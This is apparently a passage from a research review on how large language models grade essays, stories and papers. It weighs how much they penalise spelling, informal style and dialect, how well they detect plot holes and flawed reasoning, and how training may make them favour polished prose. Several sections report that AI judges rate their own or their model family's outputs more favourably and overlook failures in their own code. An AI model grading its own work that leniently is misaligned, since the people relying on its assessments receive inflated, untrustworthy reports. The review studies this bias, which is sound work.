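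Human raters also did not score the edited versions, so we cannot tell directly whether GPT-4's deduction of 0.80 points was too large. The trainee teachers tested by Jansen and colleagues offer a rough comparison. They took 0.67 points off their overall grades for about six extra errors per hundred words, which is 13% of the distance between the lowest and highest grade. GPT-4 took off 20% of that distance for about 15 extra errors, so the trainees deducted more per error. The essays and the errors differed, and the fifteenth misspelling may well matter less than the fifth, but the comparison does not support the idea that GPT-4 penalizes misspellings more than people do.

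### Graders told to ignore style

A penalty for misspellings is hardest to defend when the instructions forbid it. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) told two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to judge only whether the content was correct. The prompt included the sentence "Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style" and also forbade penalties for informal or non-standard English.

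The researchers wrote 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and a good answer to each one in standard academic English. They then rewrote every answer in three ways. One version had errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation. Another was informal, so that a solution to an equation began with "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". The last imitated non-native phrasing, such as "2x is becoming 8". Both models graded all 240 answers from 1 to 10, with almost no randomness in their output. These are the average changes for the essays:

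| Version of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation | −0.60 | −0.30 |

All six differences were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of twelve differences was significant. Qwen's mathematics grades fell by 0.40 points for non-native phrasing. The changes in these two subjects averaged about 0.07 points for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

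Jadhav and colleagues emphasise the size of the effect for informal essays, which for Llama was 4.25 in standardised units. The figure is this high mainly because the losses varied little from essay to essay. It is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses, which was only about 0.45 points. Since the model gave whole-number scores, the published figures imply that at least 16 of the 20 informal essays lost exactly two points. The 4.25 is therefore not comparable with the 0.87 for spelling in the first experiment by Jansen and colleagues, although both are called d. A two-point loss on almost every essay is still a serious problem for a grader told to ignore informal language.

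The instruction about style didn't remove the penalty for informal essays, but it may have reduced it. The models graded every answer with the same prompt, so the results don't show how many points the informal essays would have lost if the prompt hadn't mentioned style.

Part of the result may also have a less troubling explanation, because turning a formal essay into slang can remove content. If an essay says a toll "would probably reduce traffic in most large cities" and the informal version says it "would totally fix traffic", the second claim is cruder, and a grader who looks only at reasoning should give it less credit. Equations don't have this problem, because informal wording around 2x = 8 doesn't change the equation. Jadhav and colleagues argue that models become more biased as the grading becomes more subjective. Their data fit this explanation, but a loss of nuance in the rewritten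 essays would produce the same pattern. They intended to preserve the content strictly, yet describe no check by independent readers. The mathematics answers also left little room for any effect, since both models gave most of them nearly full marks.

The design has other limits. It used only twenty essay topics, although that is enough to detect effects this large. The researchers wrote the answers themselves instead of collecting them from students, and all of the originals were good, with reference scores between 7 and 10. The researchers also assigned those scores, and no human rater graded the edited versions. Given the halo effects in human grading, a teacher with the same instructions would quite likely have taken points off the informal essays too.

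Errors lowered scores the least in both models, and an informal tone lowered them three to four times as much. Here too, the amount of change may explain part of the difference, because the informal versions probably changed more words than the versions with errors. Still, a teacher who worries only about how a model treats misspellings could overlook a larger penalty for students who write the way they talk.

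### Newer models

Both of these experiments used models that are well behind current ones. The best recent test looks at reviews of research papers instead. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sampled 504 papers submitted to a large AI conference, half accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in four styles. One version imitated the vocabulary and sentence patterns that linguists associate with native academic writing, and another imitated those of non-native academic writing. The other two sounded more confident or less confident. All four had to remain grammatical and fit for publication. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the papers.

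The models strongly and consistently favoured papers that presented the same findings with more certainty. Native versus non-native style had a much smaller effect, which varied from model to model. The two-point penalties in Jadhav and colleagues' essays therefore don't seem to carry over to careful, error-free non-native prose, at least for these models and this kind of text.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked the content more thoroughly than either of the earlier teams. Depending on the style, between 57% and 80% of the sentences in the rewritten papers were identical to the originals, and software for measuring factual consistency gave the versions average scores between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. The less confident versions scored lowest, but their score rose to 0.94 when the researchers removed expressions of doubt and emphasis before comparing. These results are reassuring but not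 conclusive, because a scientist who writes that a method "appears" to work claims less than one who writes that it works, and a reviewer may reasonably respond to the difference.

The rewriting also changed confidence more than it changed how native the English sounded, which may partly explain why confidence had a larger effect on the models' judgments. The less confident papers contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident ones and 1.5 in the originals. Vocabulary was only about 10% more diverse in the native versions than in the non-native ones.

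Two smaller pieces of evidence, together with the experiment on confidence, make it likely that style alone still influences the judgement of at least some recent models, though they reveal little about the effect of spelling. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the average score that models gave human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after an LLM partly polished the wording and left the results alone. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared texts in African American Language with versions in mainstream American English, and found that reward models, which developers use to score chatbots' answers during training, often preferred the mainstream version. Neither study used student essays or added spelling mistakes.

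Huang and colleagues edited the models instead of the essays. For each of six criteria, they identified a "direction" in a small model's internal activity, added it while the model processed a grading prompt, and recorded how far the predicted score moved. The direction for spelling and punctuation moved scores most overall, while the direction for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect (−0.08 points, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.02).

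This result suggests that surface features count for more, but the two directions came from different material. The exam scores spelling only in its short answers of about 47 words, and argument relevance only in its full essays. The researchers had five pairs of texts for spelling and twelve for argument. They also point out that the direction for argument may not have captured how the models represent it. These small models' scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with the human scores.

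### What a fair test would need

To find out whether a model gives spelling too much weight relative to plot, an experimenter has to damage both in the same stories and have both people and the model grade the results. Each story would have four versions: intact, misspelled, with a broken plot, and with both kinds of damage. The fourth is needed because misspellings may lower the grade less when the plot is already broken. Freedman's 1979 experiment with twelve teachers had much of this structure. Repeating it with models and teachers grading the same versions would answer this question better than any of the experiments with models described so far.

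The size of each edit should match how much real students vary. If misspellings in ordinary essays have a standard deviation of four per hundred words, the misspelled version should have four more per hundred words than the original. For plot, trained raters could score a sample of ordinary stories, and the experimenter could then choose edits that lower the plot score by one standard deviation. The change in the grade then reflects each criterion's weight among real students. Testing several levels of damage is better than testing one, because a penalty may start only after many errors or level off. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, the scoring system's grades barely changed until about 30% of characters were wrong, so a test at a single level could find either almost no penalty for spelling or a harsh one, depending on the level chosen.

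*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) tests an automatic measure of text quality, not a grader, but its design could also be used to test how graders respond to changes in content. It introduces contradictions or reverses causes and effects in one, two or three sentences of a text. In other versions, it paraphrases the same number of sentences without changing their meaning. A test of graders needs the same control. If the paraphrased story loses half a point, then half a point of the penalty for the broken plot comes from the rewriting.

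Misspellings are easier to check, because someone who corrects them should get back the original text, word for word. The edit from "this" to "these" in the shoe-shop essay would fail this check. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) shows what can go wrong without such a check. Replacing words with synonyms hurt the accuracy of a model's grades more than typos did, in some cases because the synonym had changed the meaning of the answer. Asking raters what has changed is useful but insufficient. In the study by Huang and colleagues, two raters correctly named the damaged criterion in all 104 edited answers, but the edits may have damaged other criteria as well.

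The choice of human graders matters too. *Style Over Substance* (2023), which is unrelated to the study of research papers despite its title, had experts and crowd workers judge chatbot answers with planted errors. The crowd workers rated short answers with several major factual errors as almost as accurate as correct ones, and both groups had difficulty noticing spelling and grammar mistakes. Raters who miss errors can't set a standard for how much those errors should lower a grade, so they need training and a rubric that states how much spelling counts. No rater should see two versions of the same story. Human grading is expensive because 100 stories, with four versions each and two raters per version, require 800 gradings, even without a paraphrase or a second dose.

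The comparison should use the ratio of the spelling penalty to the plot penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trained raters take off 0.4 points for the misspellings and 1.2 for the broken plot, while a model takes off 0.3 for each. The raters penalise the misspellings a third as much as the plot, and the model penalises both equally, so relative to plot the model gives spelling three times the weight that the raters do. An experiment that changed only the language would suggest that the model is more lenient than the raters, and would miss its error, which is taking off too little for the plot.

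## How well models detect a weak plot or a weak argument

A model may deduct too little for a plot error because it failed to detect the error, or because it detected the error but barely lowered the grade. Failing to detect it would be understandable, because a grader has to compare two sentences that may be pages apart in a longer story. "Bote" is wrong on its own, but "She stepped unhurriedly into the boat" is wrong only because the storm has already torn the last boat away.

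Gaps in an argument can be harder to spot because there may be no faulty sentence to find. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gives the example of someone saying you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. The speaker leaves out the premise that links the forecast to the umbrella, but readers can easily supply it, so a teacher wouldn't mark the argument down. If a student writes that schools should start later because teenagers use their phones at night, the missing premise isn't obvious. A grader has to notice the gap and then decide whether it matters.

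### How an unreliable reading of content shifts weight to spelling

If a grader reads spelling reliably and content unreliably, its grades can become more accurate when it relies more on spelling. Suppose the true quality of a text is

Q = 0.7C + 0.3S

where C is the quality of the content and S that of the surface features. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The grader sees S exactly, but instead of C it sees C* = C + e, where e is random error with a variance of 3. The linear formula that predicts Q with the smallest average squared error then gives C* a coefficient of

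Cov(Q, C*) / Var(C*) = 0.7 / (1 + 3) = 0.175

while S keeps its coefficient of 0.3. The next table shows how closely the resulting grades follow the true content and the surface features. It also includes a grader that has the same unreliable reading of content but sticks to the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| | Correlation with content | Correlation with surface features |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.92 | 0.39 |
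| Most accurate grade | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Grade with the original weights | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The last row shows that error alone doesn't make a grader favour spelling. If the grader keeps the original weights, its grades become noisier and correlate less with spelling than true quality does. The grader gives spelling more weight only if it discounts its reading of the content.

A system trained to minimise its error against human grades learns to discount content it can't judge reliably. A model that only receives a prompt hasn't been fitted to those grades, so the idea that it also discounts content is a hypothesis. It would have to do so in some other way, such as giving a middling score to every plot it is unsure about. GPT-4o and o1 did cluster their scores for the main part of the German stories, but it's unclear whether uncertainty was the reason.

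The shift is larger when students who spell well also tend to write good content. If content (C) and surface features (S) correlate at 0.5, the best coefficients are 0.14 for C and 0.58 for S, because good spelling is then evidence of good content, which the grader measures poorly.

With independent criteria, content falls behind once the error variance exceeds 1.33, or equivalently when the grader's reading correlates with the true content at less than about 0.65. Scores from GPT-4o and o1 correlated with the German teachers' scores at about 0.6 on plot logic and above 0.8 on spelling. These figures roughly match the calculation, although noise in the teachers' scores also lowers them.

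Models don't always judge language more reliably than content. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), three English teachers and the early OpenAI model text-davinci-003 rated 200 stories from Reddit. The model's ratings matched the teachers' least on grammar (a rank correlation of 0.14) and most on relevance to the writing prompt (0.38). The low correlation on grammar may be because the instructions didn't define the term. One teacher rejected a grammar rating by ChatGPT because it had counted punctuation errors, which she didn't consider grammar.

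### Finding contradictions in stories

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested whether models can find a plot hole when asked. They took short stories, mostly old fairy tales and legends, and had an LLM pick a fact from the first act and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. Then they joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts, so that the story contradicted itself. At least three people checked each altered story, and 207 of about 300 passed. With the 207 originals, the test has 414 stories averaging 731 words.

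For the first score, a model had to say whether a story contained such an error. For the second, it also had to identify a sentence with the error and a sentence that the error contradicted. Nine undergraduate English majors did the same for 50 of the stories. Another set of 200 fairy tales averaged 2,703 words each.

| | Short: error or not | Short: error located | Long: error or not | Long: error located |
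|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

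On the short stories, the best model of 2024 already did as well as the students. Neither did very well, given that always answering "no error" earns half the points. On the long stories, most models were close to guessing, but the short-story results are a better guide to classroom grading because few school stories reach 2,700 words.

More reasoning didn't reliably help models locate errors. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 0.55 to 0.66, but o3-mini scored lower at high reasoning effort (0.47) than at low effort (0.52). Ahuja and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often made a wrong guess about an error and kept arguing for it.

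The students mostly overlooked details, while the models more often reported errors where there were none, for instance when a character was bluffing or a fairy tale contained magic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged a contradiction when a character tried on several suits after promising not to try any suit more than once.

False alarms are a serious problem for a grader because most stories have no plot hole. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 14% of the original stories even after it checked each reported error in a second request. Its accuracy of 0.74 implies that it flagged about 62% of the damaged ones. If five stories in a hundred contradicted themselves, the model would catch about three of them and wrongly flag about 13 of the other 95, so four out of five alarms would be false. The true share of false alarms may be somewhat lower, because a few of the original stories probably do contradict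 themselves.

In a later test, a model found far more contradictions than human readers did, but the readers had little time. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. A checker built on o4-mini, which searched for one category of error at a time, found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found about 14% on average. They were paid a dollar a story and got through all 200 in two days, so their results are weak evidence of what a careful teacher would find.

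The checker's precision was also higher because the average story contained five planted errors. Errors were much rarer in the 36 stories that human readers checked for *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026). An automatic judge reported eight types of error in those stories. The readers confirmed four of them, and the judge missed one other. These counts are very small, but they fit the classroom calculation.

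### Telling a better story from a worse one

A grader also has to recognise a good plot, because a story can be free of contradictions and still be dull. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) asked models which story in each of 2,480 pairs from Reddit had received more upvotes. They balanced the pairs by length and required a clear difference in votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the models without special training, with 73% correct, while small open models got between 56% and 60%. Models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%, but one type of trained model dropped to 72% when it had to write out its reasoning first.

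Upvotes measure whether readers enjoyed a story, not whether its plot holds together. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke, and that the losers weren't typically ungrammatical or incoherent. They also found that the models' choices were right more often when their explanations discussed the plot. This suggests that the models get useful information from plots, at least when they take them into account.

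*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compares models' ratings of separate qualities of 200 stories with those of human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation with the median of three annotators was lowest for logic (0.34) and highest for completeness (0.52). The logic figure is far below the 0.65 at which content loses its lead in the calculation above. But the annotators also disagreed a lot with each other. Averaged over all the qualities, a single annotator's correlation with the other two was 0.40, so Gemini, at 0.44, was about as reliable as one person by that standard.

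The models of 2023 did much worse. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) summarises a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which creative-writing experts assessed stories for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Assessments by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had almost no correlation with the experts' on any of the four. The experts agreed moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.41.

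### Judging arguments and students' reasoning

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks that involve arguments, from detecting fallacies to rating the quality of an argument. It scored most tasks with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect answers. GPT-4.1 did best overall, but averaged only 0.477 on the tasks about argument quality, the lowest average for any group of tasks. Larger models were only slightly better at these tasks than smaller ones.

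GPT-4.1 scored 0.867 at recognising personal attacks and 0.504 at rating arguments as low, medium or high in quality. This gap would be expected if models find flaws more easily when the wording reveals them, but it also has other causes. The rating task has three possible answers, while the personal-attack task has two. Even models trained specifically on the rating task scored no higher than 0.562, so the human ratings may be hard to predict.

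*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) shows a clearer contrast between language and substance. In it, GPT-4o, now an old model, graded LLM-written papers for a Polish legal exam. Its scores for style and language were close to those of the human examining committee, but its scores for the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic were much higher. It also overlooked most of the weaknesses in reasoning that the committee had listed. Overlooking such weaknesses would raise the grades and narrow the gap between sound and unsound papers, which would give substance less weight.

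Newer models still had trouble grading students' reasoning in mathematics. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students, using the problem, the solution and a rubric for each step. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was at least two points away from the expert's score on 26% of the answers. Gemini 3 Pro was that far off on 29% and GPT-5.2 on 41%. When a second person graded 50 of the answers, none of that person's scores differed from the expert's by two points or more. In 20 of the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro was that far off, the human graders had penalised a gap in the logic, such as a missing condition, more than the model did.

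All four models did better on LLM-written solutions to the same problems. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of large errors fell from 29% to 13%. This is a reason for caution about the plot-hole tests, because LLMs wrote the contradictions in both *Finding Flawed Fictions* and *Lost in Stories*. A model may find a thirteen-year-old's muddled plot harder to judge than a contradiction that another model inserted.

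More recent models and more reasoning may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three LLMs at different levels of reasoning effort, and more expensive models from the same companies, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On every set of texts with graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters, whatever the effort or price. Part of this could come from noise in the human ratings or from a shared tendency to score low. But if the models share their errors, averaging their grades won't help. This is weak evidence about plots and arguments, because most of the texts were chatbot answers and the only essays, from ELLIPSE, were graded mainly on language.

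### Finding a flaw and lowering the grade for it

In the tests of plot holes, the models were told what to look for. Someone who asks for an ordinary grade usually doesn't tell the model this, so it may overlook a flaw that it could have found. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested this with systems that write reviews of scientific papers. They edited nearly 150 papers so that the claims no longer followed from the results. For example, they changed a claim that a method outperformed several earlier kinds of model to say that it outperformed "all existing models". The reviews' scores didn't fall significantly, and their comments didn't become significantly more negative or more concerned with soundness. The systems therefore probably mostly missed the flaws, rather than noticing them and giving them little weight. Human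 reviewers might also miss one exaggerated claim in a long paper.

In other cases, a model finds the flaw but doesn't lower its score enough. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an LLM that audited 23 research projects, each with a planted flaw. The LLM correctly called the flaw critical in 22 of them but didn't lower the corresponding score as far as the rubric required. Such a model can recognize weak content, so the calculation about noise can't explain why it gives content too little weight.

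A test of detection also has to check the model's reasons. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports how often two small models, Qwen 2.5 14B and a Gemma model, noticed that a document relied on a clause that was no longer in force. Qwen raised some objection in 62% of cases and Gemma in 76%, but they objected for the right reason in only 33% and 24% of cases, respectively. A model that takes a point off a contradictory story because "the ending feels rushed" has lowered the grade without finding the contradiction.

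Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested much newer models. He planted seven errors, each in a separate copy of a model-written research report on earthquakes. Seven models then graded each copy three times using a 26-item rubric. The table shows some of the average grades, in per cent.

| Planted error | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | All seven models |
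|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 92 | 95 |
| Main finding stated wrongly | 82 | 87 | 92 |
| Analysis omits an adjustment that the text describes | 77 | 77 | 90 |
| Text promises a causal effect, analysis shows only an association | 85 | 86 | 93 |
| Random numbers presented as real data | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Six of the seven models detected the made-up data and gave the report zero, as the rubric required. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. The other errors lowered the grade little or not at all, even though one of them, a false main finding, is about as serious as a flaw in a research report can be.

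These small deductions don't prove that the models missed the errors. The rubric's 26 items share 108 points, so a report that loses every point on one item loses only about 4%. The models may have detected the false finding and deducted as much as the rubric seemed to allow. A model's grades for the same report also typically differed by almost four points from one run to the next, so a small deduction could be random variation. GPT-6 Sol's deduction of 15 points for the missing adjustment is too large to explain that way, so the model probably detected that error.

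GPT-6 Sol took only five points off for the false main finding, even though it isn't a lenient grader in general. On 56 real student projects, its grades were on average 48 points lower than those of human teaching assistants on a 100-point scale.

Even human graders don't always agree on how much a flaw should lower a grade. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive legal provision. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all pointed out the omission and gave the answer 5.5 or 6. Of the three human examiners, one gave it a 1 for the omission, another gave it a 7, reasoning that the provision was implicit, and the third gave it an 8.

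## Why training may teach models to favour polished prose

A model that reads content well may still overrate polished language because of its training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, articles and web pages. Developers then train it to follow instructions and write answers that people prefer. Either stage could teach it to associate polished language with quality. Researchers have tested parts of both explanations, mostly on chatbot answers, but it is still conjecture that they explain how models grade school essays.

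### Why misspelled text is improbable

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log P(text) = Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is a related measure that corrects for length. It is e to the power of −(1/n) log P(text), where n is the number of tokens, and it is high when the model gives the text's tokens low probabilities. Suppose every token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.2, which gives a perplexity of 5. If misspellings lower two of those probabilities to 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 14. Any reader can work out what "bote" means in the lighthouse story, but the word still has a low probability because edited text almost never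 has it there.

Text without mistakes can still be improbable to a language model. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine base models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the same problems in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The dialect versions were harder for all nine models to predict, by an average of 0.56 natural-log units per token, which makes each token about 1.75 times less probable.

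### How probability could enter a grade

An LLM grader predicts the score as the next token after the rubric and the essay. It doesn't calculate the score from perplexity, so if improbable text gets lower grades, pretraining must have linked low probability to low grades in some other way.

A model may give higher scores to text it can easily predict, whatever makes it predictable. Or it may recognise mistakes or slang and have learned that they usually go with weak content. Jadhav and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the penalties on informal essays. They argue that models are trained mostly on formal text, and that the informal language in their training data comes mainly from casual posts and reviews, but they didn't test the idea.

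Some invented numbers show how such an association could mislead a grader. Suppose half of the texts a model learns from have good content, and that 80% of the good texts but only 30% of the weak ones are free of spelling mistakes. The chance that a text has good content is then 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15) = 73% if it is clean, but only 22% if it has mistakes. Among stories by thirteen-year-olds, half of them good, perhaps 35% of the good ones and 25% of the weak ones are free of mistakes. The chances are then 58% and 46%, so spelling is weak evidence of a story's quality. A model that treated these stories like edited text would rely on spelling far too much.

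Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for what they call likelihood bias, the tendency to overrate probable text and underrate improbable text compared with human raters. They measured it as the rank correlation between log P(text) and the gap between the model's score and the human score. A value of 0 means no bias. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B rated descriptions of database entries and corrections of ungrammatical sentences. GPT-3.5's bias was 0.38 on the descriptions and 0.43 on the corrections, and Llama 2's was 0.17 and 0.21.

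In the database task, the bias was larger for relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). Predictable wording was therefore more strongly correlated with inflated scores for what a sentence said than for how it read, as one would expect if polish raised the scores for content. But these are only correlations, and they would also appear if a model's judgment of fluency influenced its other scores. The measure also doesn't correct for length. Longer sentences nearly always have lower log probabilities, so part of the bias could come from scoring long sentences too low. Ohi and colleagues also had to use Llama 2's probabilities instead of GPT-3.5's, which OpenAI didn't provide.

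### What self-preference adds

A model's own writing is usually the most predictable to it, so researchers have also tested whether familiarity contributes to self-preference, a model's tendency to overrate its own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri compared eight models' choices between pairs of chatbot answers with human choices. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of cases where they preferred the other one.

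Wataoka and colleagues could compute perplexities for six of the models, and for these they sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the six favoured the answer with lower perplexity, the one less surprising to the model, and four did so more strongly than people did. It made little difference whether the judge had written that answer itself, which suggested that self-preference was caused by familiarity rather than authorship. The researchers could not check this for GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference bias.

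Later results fit this explanation only partly. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge answers by other models. Judges favoured answers from their own family by 6.7 percentage points and assigned them about twice the probability per token. When the researchers added this difference in probability to their regression, the coefficient for family fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the preference, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and better liked. The effect of predictability was also small. In an otherwise even contest, an advantage of one standard deviation in predictability would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%.

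*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found self-preference even among outputs with similar perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, nine open-weight models were on average 1.48 times as likely to overlook a failure in their own code as in code by unrelated models. For medical answers the ratio was only 1.03. Familiarity therefore probably doesn't explain all self-preference. It could still affect how a model grades pupils' essays, but none of these studies changed the predictability of a text while keeping its quality the same.

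### What preference training rewards

In a common form of preference training, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns which answer won but not why. If the winners tend to be neater as well as more accurate, it can learn to reward neatness.

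In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons between two answers, drawn from a dataset widely used to train reward models. When only one answer contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained technical jargon, it won 54.4%. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. In one pair, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the other says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models trained on the dataset disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Across the five features tested (lists, jargon, length, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices.

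A modest imbalance in the training data thus accompanied a much stronger preference in the reward models. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as the worse one, the average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing such answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This shows that preference data can change these biases, although it doesn't prove that the data created them.

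Earlier work had shown that style could override content. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of a good and a bad answer. Each answer came in three styles, which *AdaJudge* (2026) describes as concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. When the bad answer had the more elaborate style, even the best reward models of the time struggled to do better than guessing.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) used four ordinary language models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare chatbots' answers overall and on five criteria. The chatbots' style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, against 0.88 for correctness. These correlations compare whole chatbots, not single answers, and a better chatbot tends to be better at most things, so they are weak evidence of how much weight the judges gave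 to style or correctness.

Feuer and colleagues also altered one chatbot's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the chatbot's score by 96%, while changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by 13%. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer. Replacing varied vocabulary with repetitive, bland wording lowered the score by 8%, less than the factual errors did.

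*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts written by language models. The researchers screened out serious errors and avoided large differences in length. Human experts had judged one text in each pair to be more creative. Four standard reward models picked that text only 52.7% of the time, and 14 prompted language models picked it 53.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors.

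The results don't fully support that conclusion. One of the four reward models, AceMath, was built for mathematics. Its English results are also identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying mistake. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing averaged about 65%, and the best of them reached 82% in English. The reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit stories also did well. So reward models can learn to recognise better stories, but the usual training data may not teach them to.

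*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It presents scientific ideas in several styles without changing their content, and reports that style still affects how models judge them.

### From writing preferred answers to grading essays

Preference training teaches a chatbot what to write, not how to grade, so a biased reward model doesn't automatically produce a biased grader. A formula from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, suggests one possible connection. The difference between a model before and after training works like a reward of its own:

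r(answer) = c + β log [P_after(answer) / P_before(answer)]

Here c depends only on the question, and β is a constant. An answer has a high reward if training made it more probable. Preference training therefore makes polished answers more familiar to the model. If familiarity raises grades, polished essays would benefit, but this relies on the same untested assumption as before.

Prompted chatbots share some of the reward models' preferences. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose vague answers much more often than people did. These answers made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. A grader with this preference would overrate a pupil who lists five reasons without developing any.

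Other findings may not carry over to school essays. Chatbots rarely misspell words, so comparisons of their answers can teach a reward model little about a text with twenty misspellings per hundred words. The stylistic features in these studies were mostly lists, length, jargon and tone, and pupils seldom put lists in a story. Reward models preferred the wordier of two chatbot answers 60% of the time, but all 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested on American school essays graded long essays lower than people did.

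A judge of chatbot answers often has to check facts, and may rely on style when it can't. A thirteen-year-old's story requires little outside knowledge, so a model grading it may have less need to rely on style. But misspellings can make the story harder to follow, which almost never happens with a chatbot's answer.

Dialect is a closer comparison than formatting, because both versions of a text can say the same thing in ordinary sentences. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, and all of them preferred texts in mainstream American English to versions that software had translated into African American Language. With pairs written by people, only six preferred the mainstream version, and nine significantly preferred the African American one. Most of those pairs matched an original African American tweet with a person's rewrite in mainstream English, so some reward models may have penalised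 rewriting more than dialect. The models also scored the human-written pairs without a prompt, which isn't how developers normally use reward models.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test where the association comes from by having a base model and its tuned version grade the same essays with and without misspellings. If it comes from pretraining, the base model should already take points off for misspellings. If preference training creates it, the deduction should appear or grow in the tuned version. Base models often don't follow instructions, but researchers can show them a few graded essays and read off the probability of each possible score. The two versions may spread their scores differently, so the ratio of the spelling penalty to the plot penalty is again the right measure.

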